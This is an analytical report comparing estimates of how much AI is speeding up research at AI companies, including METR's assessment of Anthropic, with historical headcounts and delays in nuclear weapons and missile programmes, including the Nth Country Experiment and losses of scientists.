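Progress is now about 1.5 times as fast. The researcher now spends two and a half weeks on each improvement instead of six, so output per week of human effort is 2.4 times as high. Tool use might have risen a hundredfold, from $6 a day to $600. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, the other steps would still take six weeks, so progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast as before.

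Real researchers adapt, for instance by writing extra code to get more out of each experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, worked out what the figure might mean for research. The simplest version of the calculation is

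U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the increase in each researcher's output. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8.

Research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. If computing stays the same, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the pace, and researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double it.

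The estimate is uncertain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. The half share for coding is a guess. Agents may also write longer programs for the same purpose, as developers using AI did in an early 2025 METR experiment, where they produced about 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for that lowers the gain in researchers' output to a factor of about 2. Researchers may also be producing code of little value because coding has become so easy. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5, counting only agents' help with code.

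There is some evidence that chips are scarce inside these companies. In August OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra models, and in the following week the Astra models' share of the chips used in one kind of training fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers evidently had other uses waiting for it.

In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that standard growth models ignore the difficulty of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. A thousand virtual researchers may therefore achieve much less than ten times what a hundred would.

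### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

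The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals'. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

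Outsiders cannot check the whole case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic believes it has know-how its rivals lack.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. By that estimate, a pace that doubled with AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers has strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that counting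 those chips separately cuts AI's share to less than half. Part of the disagreement is over whether to credit AI for the extra chips, since AI may be the reason they were worth buying. Faster hiring is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in 2024 as well as in the past year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to explain the doubling in the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Labour is only about half of what goes into finding them, so its speed must have risen by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up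 at about twelve times.

These numbers are far above Kwa's 2.5. Some of the gap may be because models improved between the spring and the autumn, and because Kwa left out help with work other than coding. But Cotra's figure is also inferred from the doubling, so it is too high if the doubling is overstated. The staff's own estimates deserve little weight. Kwa recalls that the developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's engineers have now.

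Anthropic's public position has moved in the same direction as METR's. In April the company described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling attributable to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already met that threshold.

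### How many people the work still needs

If AI makes each researcher 2.5 times as productive, 60 people could in principle do what a team of 150 did before. The best support for this is that researchers at OpenAI seem to ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams there held office hours to help others with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to. Newcomers can now learn from an AI agent, at any hour, some of what they once had to learn from experienced staff, which should shorten the time a replacement needs to become productive.

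But Anthropic nearly tripled its technical staff in the same year that agents took over much of its coding. Cheaper AI labour can lead a company to hire more people, because it makes each researcher more productive and therefore worth more to the company. A team of 60 with agents could keep up the old pace, but it would fall behind a rival that had both the agents and the full staff.

The team would also need good agents. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more computing power. An established developer that lost researchers would keep those models, while a new team would have to start with weaker ones.

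AI labour may also leave fewer people who understand the work. When agents do most of the coding and troubleshooting, the scarce human skills are choosing what to try and noticing when a result is wrong, and fewer people may get enough practice to become good at them. The same empty office hours are evidence of this, because experienced engineers also used those sessions to pass on what they knew. Anthropic's smaller intake of junior staff is further evidence. Kwa raises the possibility that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers will no longer have time to read the code at all.

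In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by agent use accounted for more than twice as much agent labour as the bottom half combined. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. If the heavy users also make the important technical choices, a developer with thousands of researchers could depend on a few hundred of them. Heavy spending on agents is weak evidence that they do, though, because someone who runs twenty agents at once may understand each project less well than a colleague who runs one.

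The evidence that AI replaces routine labour is stronger than the evidence that human understanding is shrinking. OpenAI's September measures cover what agents do, how often they succeed and when people intervene, but not whether the company's researchers could still diagnose a failed training run without an agent's help.

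## How many people designed nuclear weapons and missiles

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The laboratory that designed the bombs had a technical staff of about 3,000. Four decades later, experienced American designers thought only 50 to 70 people in the country were really good at the job.

Weapons designers are the scientists and engineers who work on the design of a warhead or missile, excluding production and support staff. Few programmes counted designers separately, so their numbers are much less certain than figures for total employment. The count also depends on whether it includes everyone who can contribute or only those who can lead, as it does for AI researchers.

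### The Manhattan Project and Los Alamos

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to trace the project's employment month by month. The total reached 125,310 in mid-1944, less than two years after the project was little more than a theory. Most of these people built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced uranium and plutonium.

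Far more people passed through the Manhattan Project than worked there at any one time. It had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the war ended in August 1945. His estimate assumes that the project replaced about 17% of its workforce every month. Turnover among some groups rose sharply after the war, so the wartime rate may have been lower, which would mean fewer hires before August 1945. Some people may also have been hired more than once.

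The Manhattan Project could tolerate high turnover among its construction workers. Hanford lost an average of 20% of them a month, and Oak Ridge lost 17%. The rate was 6.6% for the Oak Ridge plant operators, who needed more training. Recruiters kept finding replacements because most of the jobs required skills that were common in the wider economy.

Wellerstein puts the staff of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, at a couple of thousand at most, while MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives a technical staff of around 3,000. Wellerstein's monthly figures cover contractors, so they probably leave out the technically trained soldiers the army sent there. By MacKenzie's figure, Los Alamos had only about 2.4% of the project's peak workforce.

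Even 3,000 overstates the number of designers. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) gives the site's purpose as development, final processing, assembly and testing, so some of the technical staff purified metal or made explosives. An exact breakdown would be hard to reconstruct because the early managers did much of their business orally for secrecy and destroyed some of their records.

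The founders had expected to need very few people. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the uranium or plutonium was available.

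The technical staff grew to about 70 times the size of the whole laboratory in that first plan. One reason was a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos, but MacKenzie attributes most of the growth to engineering problems that the physicists had taken for granted. Plutonium from the reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples studied earlier, so in July 1944 the laboratory had to abandon one of its two main designs. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling very small specimens. A group of women, many of them married to the scientists, did the calculations on mechanical calculators, with each woman doing one kind of arithmetic.

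By 1945 most recruits had narrow jobs in a large organisation. A few people understood how the parts fitted together, but they could not have made all the parts themselves. Staff size is therefore a poor measure of how many people were indispensable, but counting only the leading physicists would leave out others the work required.

### The Soviet programme in 1949 and 1992

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy the bomb because they knew it worked.

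Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, requested 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, and officials asked why he needed so many. According to MacKenzie, the laboratory eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later recalled that his colleagues had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. They also had trouble with engineering and mass production, and the government brought in senior engineers to run that work. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Fuchs's description arrived.

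Wellerstein mentions estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, but he does not give a source for them, so the figure is only a rough guide. It is close to the American total for the whole war and is not comparable to the American peak of 125,310.

The best-known estimates of the number of Soviet designers come from 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Western governments worried that unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. In January, CIA director Robert Gates told the US Senate that nearly a million former Soviet citizens were involved in producing nuclear weapons. Only one or two thousand of them could design one, according to the account of his testimony in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. The paper also includes a separate estimate that 3,000 to 5,000 people had experience making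 plutonium or enriching uranium.

A British minister gave different figures in a written answer to Parliament in November (Hansard, 1992). He said that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of producing nuclear weapons, and that 2,000 to 3,000 of them had access to the most sensitive information.

The two governments' estimates can be reconciled, because the American million evidently includes labourers, clerks and factory staff, while the British figures cover only scientists. A manager or a plutonium specialist could have seen sensitive documents without being able to design a weapon, which would explain why the British group is somewhat larger than Gates's group of designers. Neither source explains how officials made their estimates, and intelligence agencies had limited access to the Soviet laboratories. A range of 1,000 to 3,000 designers is therefore reasonable only as a rough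 estimate.

Designers made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the people in the Soviet weapons complex, by Gates's figures. This can't fairly be compared with Los Alamos's much larger share of the Manhattan Project, because the Soviet complex was by then producing and maintaining a huge arsenal, which takes far more production workers than building a first bomb.

### Britain, France and China

Britain began its bomb programme in 1947 with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They compiled a manual from memory and hoped to avoid repeating the American work. Planners in 1944 had expected a staff of fewer than 400 for all atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, including over 1,000 working on weapons.

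The first British test came that year, five years after the programme began. Other parts of the government had been reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money than the United States for making plutonium. MacKenzie also describes practical problems that the veterans of Los Alamos could not solve from memory, because twenty people could not have taken part in everything that a laboratory of 3,000 did.

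France started work on a bomb in 1955 and tested one in 1960. It had more than 750 people on the project in 1957, excluding those who produced plutonium, and tripled that number in two years. Two research centres divided the work, one handling nuclear materials and the other explosives.

China took about nine years, from 1955 to 1964, to develop its first nuclear weapon. Soviet advisers helped with reactors and training but shared little about weapon design, and they left in 1960. The Chinese effort involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants given basic training in looking for and refining uranium. No reliable count of the designers is available, and the total is little help in estimating their number.

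All these programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though they started with proof that a bomb was possible. Design was not necessarily the slow part, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and the United States had spent more on that than most governments could afford.

### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa shows how small a programme can be if its aims are modest. It began in 1971 and had a usable device in 1979, according to MacKenzie's chronology. David Albright, a physicist who studied the programme after the government disclosed it in 1993, estimated that the state arms company had about 100 people at its bomb facility in the early 1980s. About 40 of them worked directly on weapons, and only about 20 built the devices. By the time the government cancelled the programme in 1989, the staff had grown to around 300, about half of them on weapons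 work.

These figures leave out the people who enriched the uranium. South Africa had also chosen a simpler kind of bomb than most countries and built only six. In the other successful programmes for which MacKenzie gives the size of the design team, it ranged from several hundred people to a thousand or more, but those programmes were planning large and increasingly advanced arsenals, and some of their staff were preparing for the next weapon.

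Iraq's programme had more people and much less success. It began in the mid-1970s and had not produced a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Later estimates of the total staff range from several thousand to about 20,000, depending on which organisations and support workers are included. Inspectors found at least five designs, each better than the last, but no final design.

Iraq had bought advanced equipment from companies in several Western countries and collected a great deal of published research. MacKenzie quotes a description of the programme's "lack of skilled personnel" as its Achilles heel, and the shortage affected both uranium production and weapon design. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, which left Iraq with the harder job of enriching uranium. Iraq's failure is therefore evidence that money and equipment are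 not enough, though it cannot show how much of the delay came from inexperienced designers.

### Rocket teams

Missile programmes had the same mixture of designers, production workers and support staff. The German army's rocket group began work near Berlin in 1932 and moved to Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. Its V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, flew successfully in October 1942, and Germany began using it against cities in September 1944.

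Histories usually say that up to 12,000 people worked at Peenemünde at one time. That total includes builders, forced labourers and people working on the air force's separate weapons. Most V-2s were built elsewhere, in an underground factory where the Germans used concentration camp prisoners in murderous conditions. After the war the United States first recruited about 120 of the rocket specialists, which roughly indicates how many people it considered most valuable. Certainly more people than that did design work, perhaps several thousand if the count includes everyone in the development workshops and test stands.

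The later American programme was much bigger. The US Air Force gave its first intercontinental missile, Atlas, top priority in 1954 and put it into service in 1959. The figures usually quoted for the Air Force's whole ballistic missile effort are about 70,000 people, including 18,000 scientists and technical experts, at 17 main contractors and thousands of smaller firms. These numbers cover several missiles, and many of the 18,000 must have worked on testing, manufacturing or launch sites.

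If these estimates are roughly right, technical staff made up about a quarter of the American missile workforce, a much higher proportion than in the Manhattan Project. A missile programme doesn't need plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Missile work was also spread across many companies, whereas nuclear design was usually concentrated in one or two laboratories.

### Can a country forget how to design a bomb?

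MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as documents. If a country stopped designing weapons and trained no new designers, much of the skill would be lost even though the documents survived. People who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

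They suggested that two generations might be long enough for this to happen. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in the sense that nobody could build them just by following the old drawings. They meant that recovering the skill would take time and effort, even if people still knew the physics.

They based part of their case on the history of Los Alamos, where much work remained even once the physics was known. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American and British weapons laboratories, including computing specialists. MacKenzie's book reprints the results.

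The designers did not trust computer programs alone to predict an explosion, even though they had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines. One designer said that the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. A prediction within 25% of the measured result counted as pretty good. Before using a new program, the laboratories checked it against past tests.

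Designers filled the gaps with judgement, which they acquired slowly. A new recruit with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and found it impossible. Designers also checked one another's work intensively, and senior designers reviewed younger ones' proposals. An anthropologist who studied Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, heard that perhaps one proposal in twenty was ever tested.

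Two interviewees estimated how many people had this judgement in the late 1980s. One counted about 50 good designers in the United States, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. The other counted about 40 at Livermore and 30 at Los Alamos, and said these were the only people who understood nuclear explosions. The numbers had fallen much further by 1994.

Gates's lower estimate for the Soviet Union is at least fourteen times as large as these figures, but that doesn't mean the Soviet laboratories had fourteen times as much talent. Gates probably meant to count everyone who could help another country design a bomb. The Americans were counting colleagues whose judgement they trusted, and may have been strict about whom they included.

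Even fewer people have taken a weapon all the way from an idea to the armed forces. In 2005 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency said that those still working at the laboratories could all fit in one bus and that most of them could "retire tomorrow", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. The United States had by then not tested a nuclear weapon for more than a decade, so younger staff had never been able to complete the same training.

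An earlier US pause in testing, which lasted about three years from 1958, gives some idea of the danger. Interviewees recalled that staff grew more confident in their calculations during those years, especially after some senior people left. When testing resumed, one experiment showed that the models had badly underestimated an effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons already in the arsenal. The episode is good evidence that experts can become too confident in their work when they can't test it, but weaker evidence that the staff had forgotten how to design weapons, since they found the fault fairly quickly.

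### Objections to the tacit-knowledge argument

Designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of their own experience. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they could argue against one by claiming that only testing could keep their judgement sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, but point out that the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, as did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

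The interviews were also mainly about compact, highly refined weapons, in which small errors can cause failure. Older and cruder designs tolerate larger errors. A country that wanted only a few crude bombs might manage with much less judgement, and the small size of South Africa's team supports this.

The strongest evidence against the argument is that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. If experience were essential, beginners should have failed more often. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that these countries took years and repeated much of the original work, so their scientists were no longer beginners by the time of the tests. That seems right, but it also means a determined group can acquire the missing experience without a teacher.

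Livermore opened in 1952 with a core of about 40 people from Berkeley, few of whom had designed a weapon. They had access to Los Alamos's documents and did not have to make their own uranium or plutonium. Their first two tests failed, the third was a serious disappointment, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. This was partly because Livermore deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones. It was also on poor terms with Los Alamos, so its staff got little personal help beyond the documents.

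Pakistan apparently had even more direct instructions. American officials said that China had given it a complete, tested design, but that it still took Pakistan several years to master one of the main parts. One official said that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". These claims come from intelligence officials and are hard to check because the programme was secret, but they fit the British and Soviet experience of copying.

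MacKenzie and Spinardi list other limits to their argument. Future designers would know that a bomb is possible, which would save them from some dead ends and make funding easier to get. They could recruit people with experience in nuclear power or conventional explosives. Machines and software now do some of the work that once required skilled people. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less in the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Three of the four countries that followed the United States completed that step faster than it had.

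On balance, the evidence supports the claim that lost experience would cause delay. The length of the delay is uncertain, because in almost every case the country was making its nuclear material while learning to design a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate the delay in months or years from these histories.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much a few capable people could do without experience in nuclear weapons design. The name reflected a worry at the time that, after the first four countries had the bomb, an unknown "Nth" country might be next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government records, has collected the surviving documents.

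The laboratory picked two young physicists with new doctorates and asked them to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon. A third joined in March 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the organisers chose them partly for their ignorance of the subject. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified publications.

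The organisers kept the physicists apart from the weapons staff and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one could give them hints, even through a facial expression. When the physicists wanted to try an experiment, they sent a written description through an intermediary to experienced designers, who calculated what would have happened.

The work was supposed to last a year but took nearly three. The physicists finished a draft of their final report in December 1966, and the design had a "hypothetical test" the following April. They had spent about three person-years on the work. Livermore told other government agencies that the experiment had succeeded. One participant later recalled a senior designer telling them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable in power to the one dropped on Hiroshima.

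Three person-years is tiny next to the thousands that Los Alamos must have used. The physicists noted that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb could work and had twenty years of published research on nuclear physics, reactors and explosives. They also chose a harder kind of design because it interested them, and said they could have finished an easier one much sooner.

The result is strong evidence that talented outsiders can learn the basic principles of weapon design from public sources. It directly challenges the view that only a few people know the secret, but it is a weaker challenge to MacKenzie and Spinardi, who never claimed that the basic ideas were secret and whose argument is largely about making a weapon that works.

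Nobody built the bomb that the physicists designed. A machine shop could reportedly have made it from their report, but British and Soviet engineers also started with good descriptions and then spent years learning to make the parts. Real materials have flaws that do not appear in a drawing. Livermore's own experts judged that the design would have worked, but outsiders cannot check this because the government has censored most of the details.

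The experiment also assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and a supply of plutonium. According to estimates in an appendix to the report, the plutonium plants alone would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. Dennis lists other needs that three people with a library could not meet: chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

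The physicists were not typical, either. Livermore hired selectively, and the organisers placed all three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, the senior designer who edited the report suggested that they could not.

Livermore's designers were kept off the design team, but their written answers may have been its greatest help. Whenever the physicists proposed an experiment, the designers calculated the result from years of real tests, so the physicists didn't have to build equipment, wait for a measurement or wonder whether it was wrong. A country working alone would get its answers much more slowly.

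### The programmes compared

In the table, "firm" means that a figure comes from good records or well-established dates. "Rough" means an informed estimate or a count with unclear boundaries, and "weak" means a second-hand or disputed figure. Counts of design staff often include engineers and technicians who did other weapons work. Each time period ends at the first successful nuclear test or usable device or, for missiles, at the stated milestone.

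| Programme | Total employment | Design staff | Main design sites | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak (firm); about 485,000 in all by August 1945 (rough) | Up to about 3,000 (rough) | 1 (firm) | 3 years, 1942–45 (firm) |
| Soviet Union, first bomb | About 600,000 in all (weak) | Many times 70 (weak) | 1 (firm) | 4 years, 1945–49 (firm) |
| Soviet complex in 1992 | Nearly 1 million (rough) | 1,000–3,000 (rough) | 2 (firm) | Not applicable |
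| Britain | Over 5,000 in 1952, excluding industrial workers (firm) | Over 1,000 (rough) | Several (rough) | 5 years, 1947–52 (firm) |
| France | No reliable total | Over 750 in 1957, tripling by 1959 (rough) | 2 (firm) | 5 years, 1955–60 (firm) |
| China | Several hundred thousand (rough) | No reliable count | No reliable count | About 9 years, 1955–64 (rough) |
| South Africa | About 100, later 300, excluding uranium production (rough) | About 40, later 150 (rough) | 1 (rough) | About 8 years, 1971–79 (rough) |
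| Iraq before 1991 | Several thousand to 20,000 (weak) | No reliable count | Several (rough) | No bomb after about 15 years (rough) |
| United States, late 1980s | No comparable total | 50–70 experienced designers (rough) | 2 (firm) | Not applicable |
| Nth Country Experiment | 3, excluding support (firm) | 3 (firm) | 1 (firm) | About 3 years for a paper design, 1964–67 (firm) |
| Peenemünde | Up to 12,000 at a time (rough) | About 120 to several thousand (weak) | 1 (firm) | 10 years to first successful V-2 flight, 1932–42 (firm) |
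| US Air Force ballistic missiles | About 70,000 (weak) | Up to 18,000 (weak) | Many (rough) | 5 years to Atlas entering service, 1954–59 (firm) |

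## What happened when weapons programmes lost scientists

In the best-documented cases, weapons programmes that lost experts fell behind by six weeks to about a year, and none clearly stopped because of the loss. These estimates are poor evidence of how much the experts mattered, because almost every loss coincided with bombing, military defeat or a factory closure, any of which would have delayed the work anyway.

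| Loss | People lost | Share of the programme | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air raid on Peenemünde, 1943 | 2 leading specialists | Under 2% of the leading staff | 6 weeks to 6 months | The raid's leader and later writers |
| German rocket specialists taken abroad after 1945 | A few hundred | Most of the leading staff | None possible | The programme had already ended |
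| Killings in Iran, 2010–20 | 5 to 10 | Unknown, but small | No figure in months | Outside analysts, who judged it short |
| Killings in Iran, June 2025 | 14 to 19 | Unknown, perhaps 0.4% to 4% | 3 to 9 months, including the effect of bombing | US intelligence |
| Fogbank, a US warhead material | No count | Almost all the production experts | About 1 year | Congressional auditors |

### The air raid on Peenemünde

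On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers attacked the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, partly to kill as many of its scientific and technical staff as possible. In an account published by The National Archives, the officer who led the raid later wrote that 250 scientific workers had died and that the German V-weapons had been delayed by six months. Defense Media Network puts the delay at about six weeks and says that only two important people died. Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* also gives two deaths among the leading scientists, and reports that post-war research generally puts the delay at about two months.

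The officer's death toll cannot be right, since later counts put the German dead at about 180. The raid also killed at least 500 forced labourers. The officer was writing about his own operation, with limited knowledge of what had happened on the ground, so his six-month estimate also deserves less weight than the later ones.

The two people who died were a tiny fraction of the site's workforce of up to 12,000. Even among the 120 or so specialists whom the United States first recruited after the war, two people would have been less than 2%. One of the dead, Walter Thiel, had supplied the decisive ideas for the V-2's engine, but the rocket had flown successfully ten months before his death, so most of what he knew about the engine was already built into it.

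Damage to buildings and the move that followed must therefore account for most of the delay. According to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde*, the Germans decided within days to move production underground. The new factory produced its first mass-produced missiles in January 1944, five months after the raid, according to Petersen's *Engineering Consent* (2005). By April 1945, when American soldiers reached the factory, nearly 2,200 missiles had hit London and Antwerp, and perhaps 20,000 prisoners had died in the factory's camps.

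### German rocket specialists after 1945

Germany lost far more of its rocket experts after the war than during it. The Americans took a group of about 120, which included most of the programme's leaders. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, many of them against their will. Probably a couple of hundred of them had worked on rockets.

Losing these people did not delay a German rocket programme, because Germany would not have had one even if they had all stayed. It had surrendered, and the Allies had forbidden it to build missiles.

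It is easier to see what the United States and the Soviet Union gained by taking German rocket scientists. The group in the United States helped launch captured V-2s in 1946, but the first large missile it designed there, the Redstone, did not fly until 1953. The Soviet Union tested its own copy of the V-2 in 1948. It kept the Germans away from its most important projects and sent most of them home in the early 1950s. In 1957 it launched the first intercontinental missile, although the United States had the more senior Germans.

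Soviet engineers evidently learned what they needed within a few years. The Germans may have shortened that time, but captured rockets, drawings and factory equipment arrived with them.

### Killings of Iranian scientists before 2025

Counts of the Iranian scientists killed before 2025 differ. RFE/RL's *The Black List* counted at least five who were murdered or died in unclear circumstances between 2007 and November 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six killings, most of them in 2010–2012 and 2020. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark count ten since 2007, in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. Some of the difference probably comes from whether a count includes possible accidents and how closely a victim had to be connected with nuclear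 work.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the delay in months. The institute judges that these earlier killings were disruptive at first but manageable in the long term, though it thinks the later ones did lasting damage.

The best-known victim was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's effort to design a warhead. When he was killed in November 2020, the *Washington Post* reported that his death would have little effect on the existing nuclear programme. That is plausible, since US intelligence believes Iran halted the warhead effort in 2003, and uranium enrichment, the part of the programme that was growing in 2020, depended on other people. Perkovich (2020) argued in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* that the killing had less to do with preventing a bomb than with causing trouble between Iran and the incoming American administration. If so, those who ordered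 it would not have seen it as a failure even if it caused no delay.

### The killings of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel killed many more scientists within days, during a war in which it and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Early reports put the number of deaths at 14 or more. The institute later identified 19 people killed. Eleven were on a list published by the Israeli military, and the other eight were named only in the Iranian press. Little is publicly known about those eight, and the institute could not establish whether any of them had worked for Iran's warhead effort or its successor. One had done some research relevant to computer codes for nuclear weapons, and another's work had military uses. The eight also included the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list and a man who may have died only because he was in a neighbouring building. In July 2026 Israel's prime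 minister said 20 nuclear experts had been killed in the past year, according to CCTV's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026).

The share of the programme's scientists who died is uncertain because outsiders do not know how many Iranians have the relevant skills. One Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, while Jordan and Whitlark suggest that thousands more may be working in the country. Eleven deaths would be 3.7% of 300 scientists and 0.4% of 3,000.

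These percentages understate the loss of experience. Nine of the 11 had worked on the warhead effort before 2003, and six had been senior managers in the organisation that succeeded it. The president of a Tehran university where five of them were professors admitted that filling the gap would take time. But their average age was 60, so Iran would have had to replace many of them before long.

The best public estimate of the delay comes from US intelligence. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that, before the June war, American analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and that afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year. This implies a delay of three to nine months, with a midpoint of about six. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, although a second American and Israeli campaign had begun in February.

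It covers everything that happened in June, including the strikes that destroyed or severely damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and gives no separate figure for the killings. Albright told the reporters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. This differs from delay, because a country might finish a weapon on time but not trust it enough to rely on it.

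Later assessments agree that Iran could recover. Former Israeli security and intelligence officials said in July that it still had the expertise to rebuild, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran probably still has enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026) reports that in November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai called the delay significant but thought Iran had kept the resources it needed. None of these assessments separately quantifies the effect of losing the scientists.

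### Fogbank

The United States lost some weapons expertise without enemy action. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The country made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. When the nuclear weapons agency needed more to refurbish old warheads, it found that it no longer knew how to make the material.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2009 that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration had spent $69 million on problems with Fogbank. According to passages quoted in domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the original process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. It had also demolished the old factory in the 1990s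 and had to build a new one.

The agency denied having lost the knowledge but accepted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, according to answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A separate commentary from the Center blamed bad management. The auditors had found that the agency planned for the risk but did not carry out the plan effectively. The Arms Control Association also cites an unrealistic timetable and disagreements over safety as causes.

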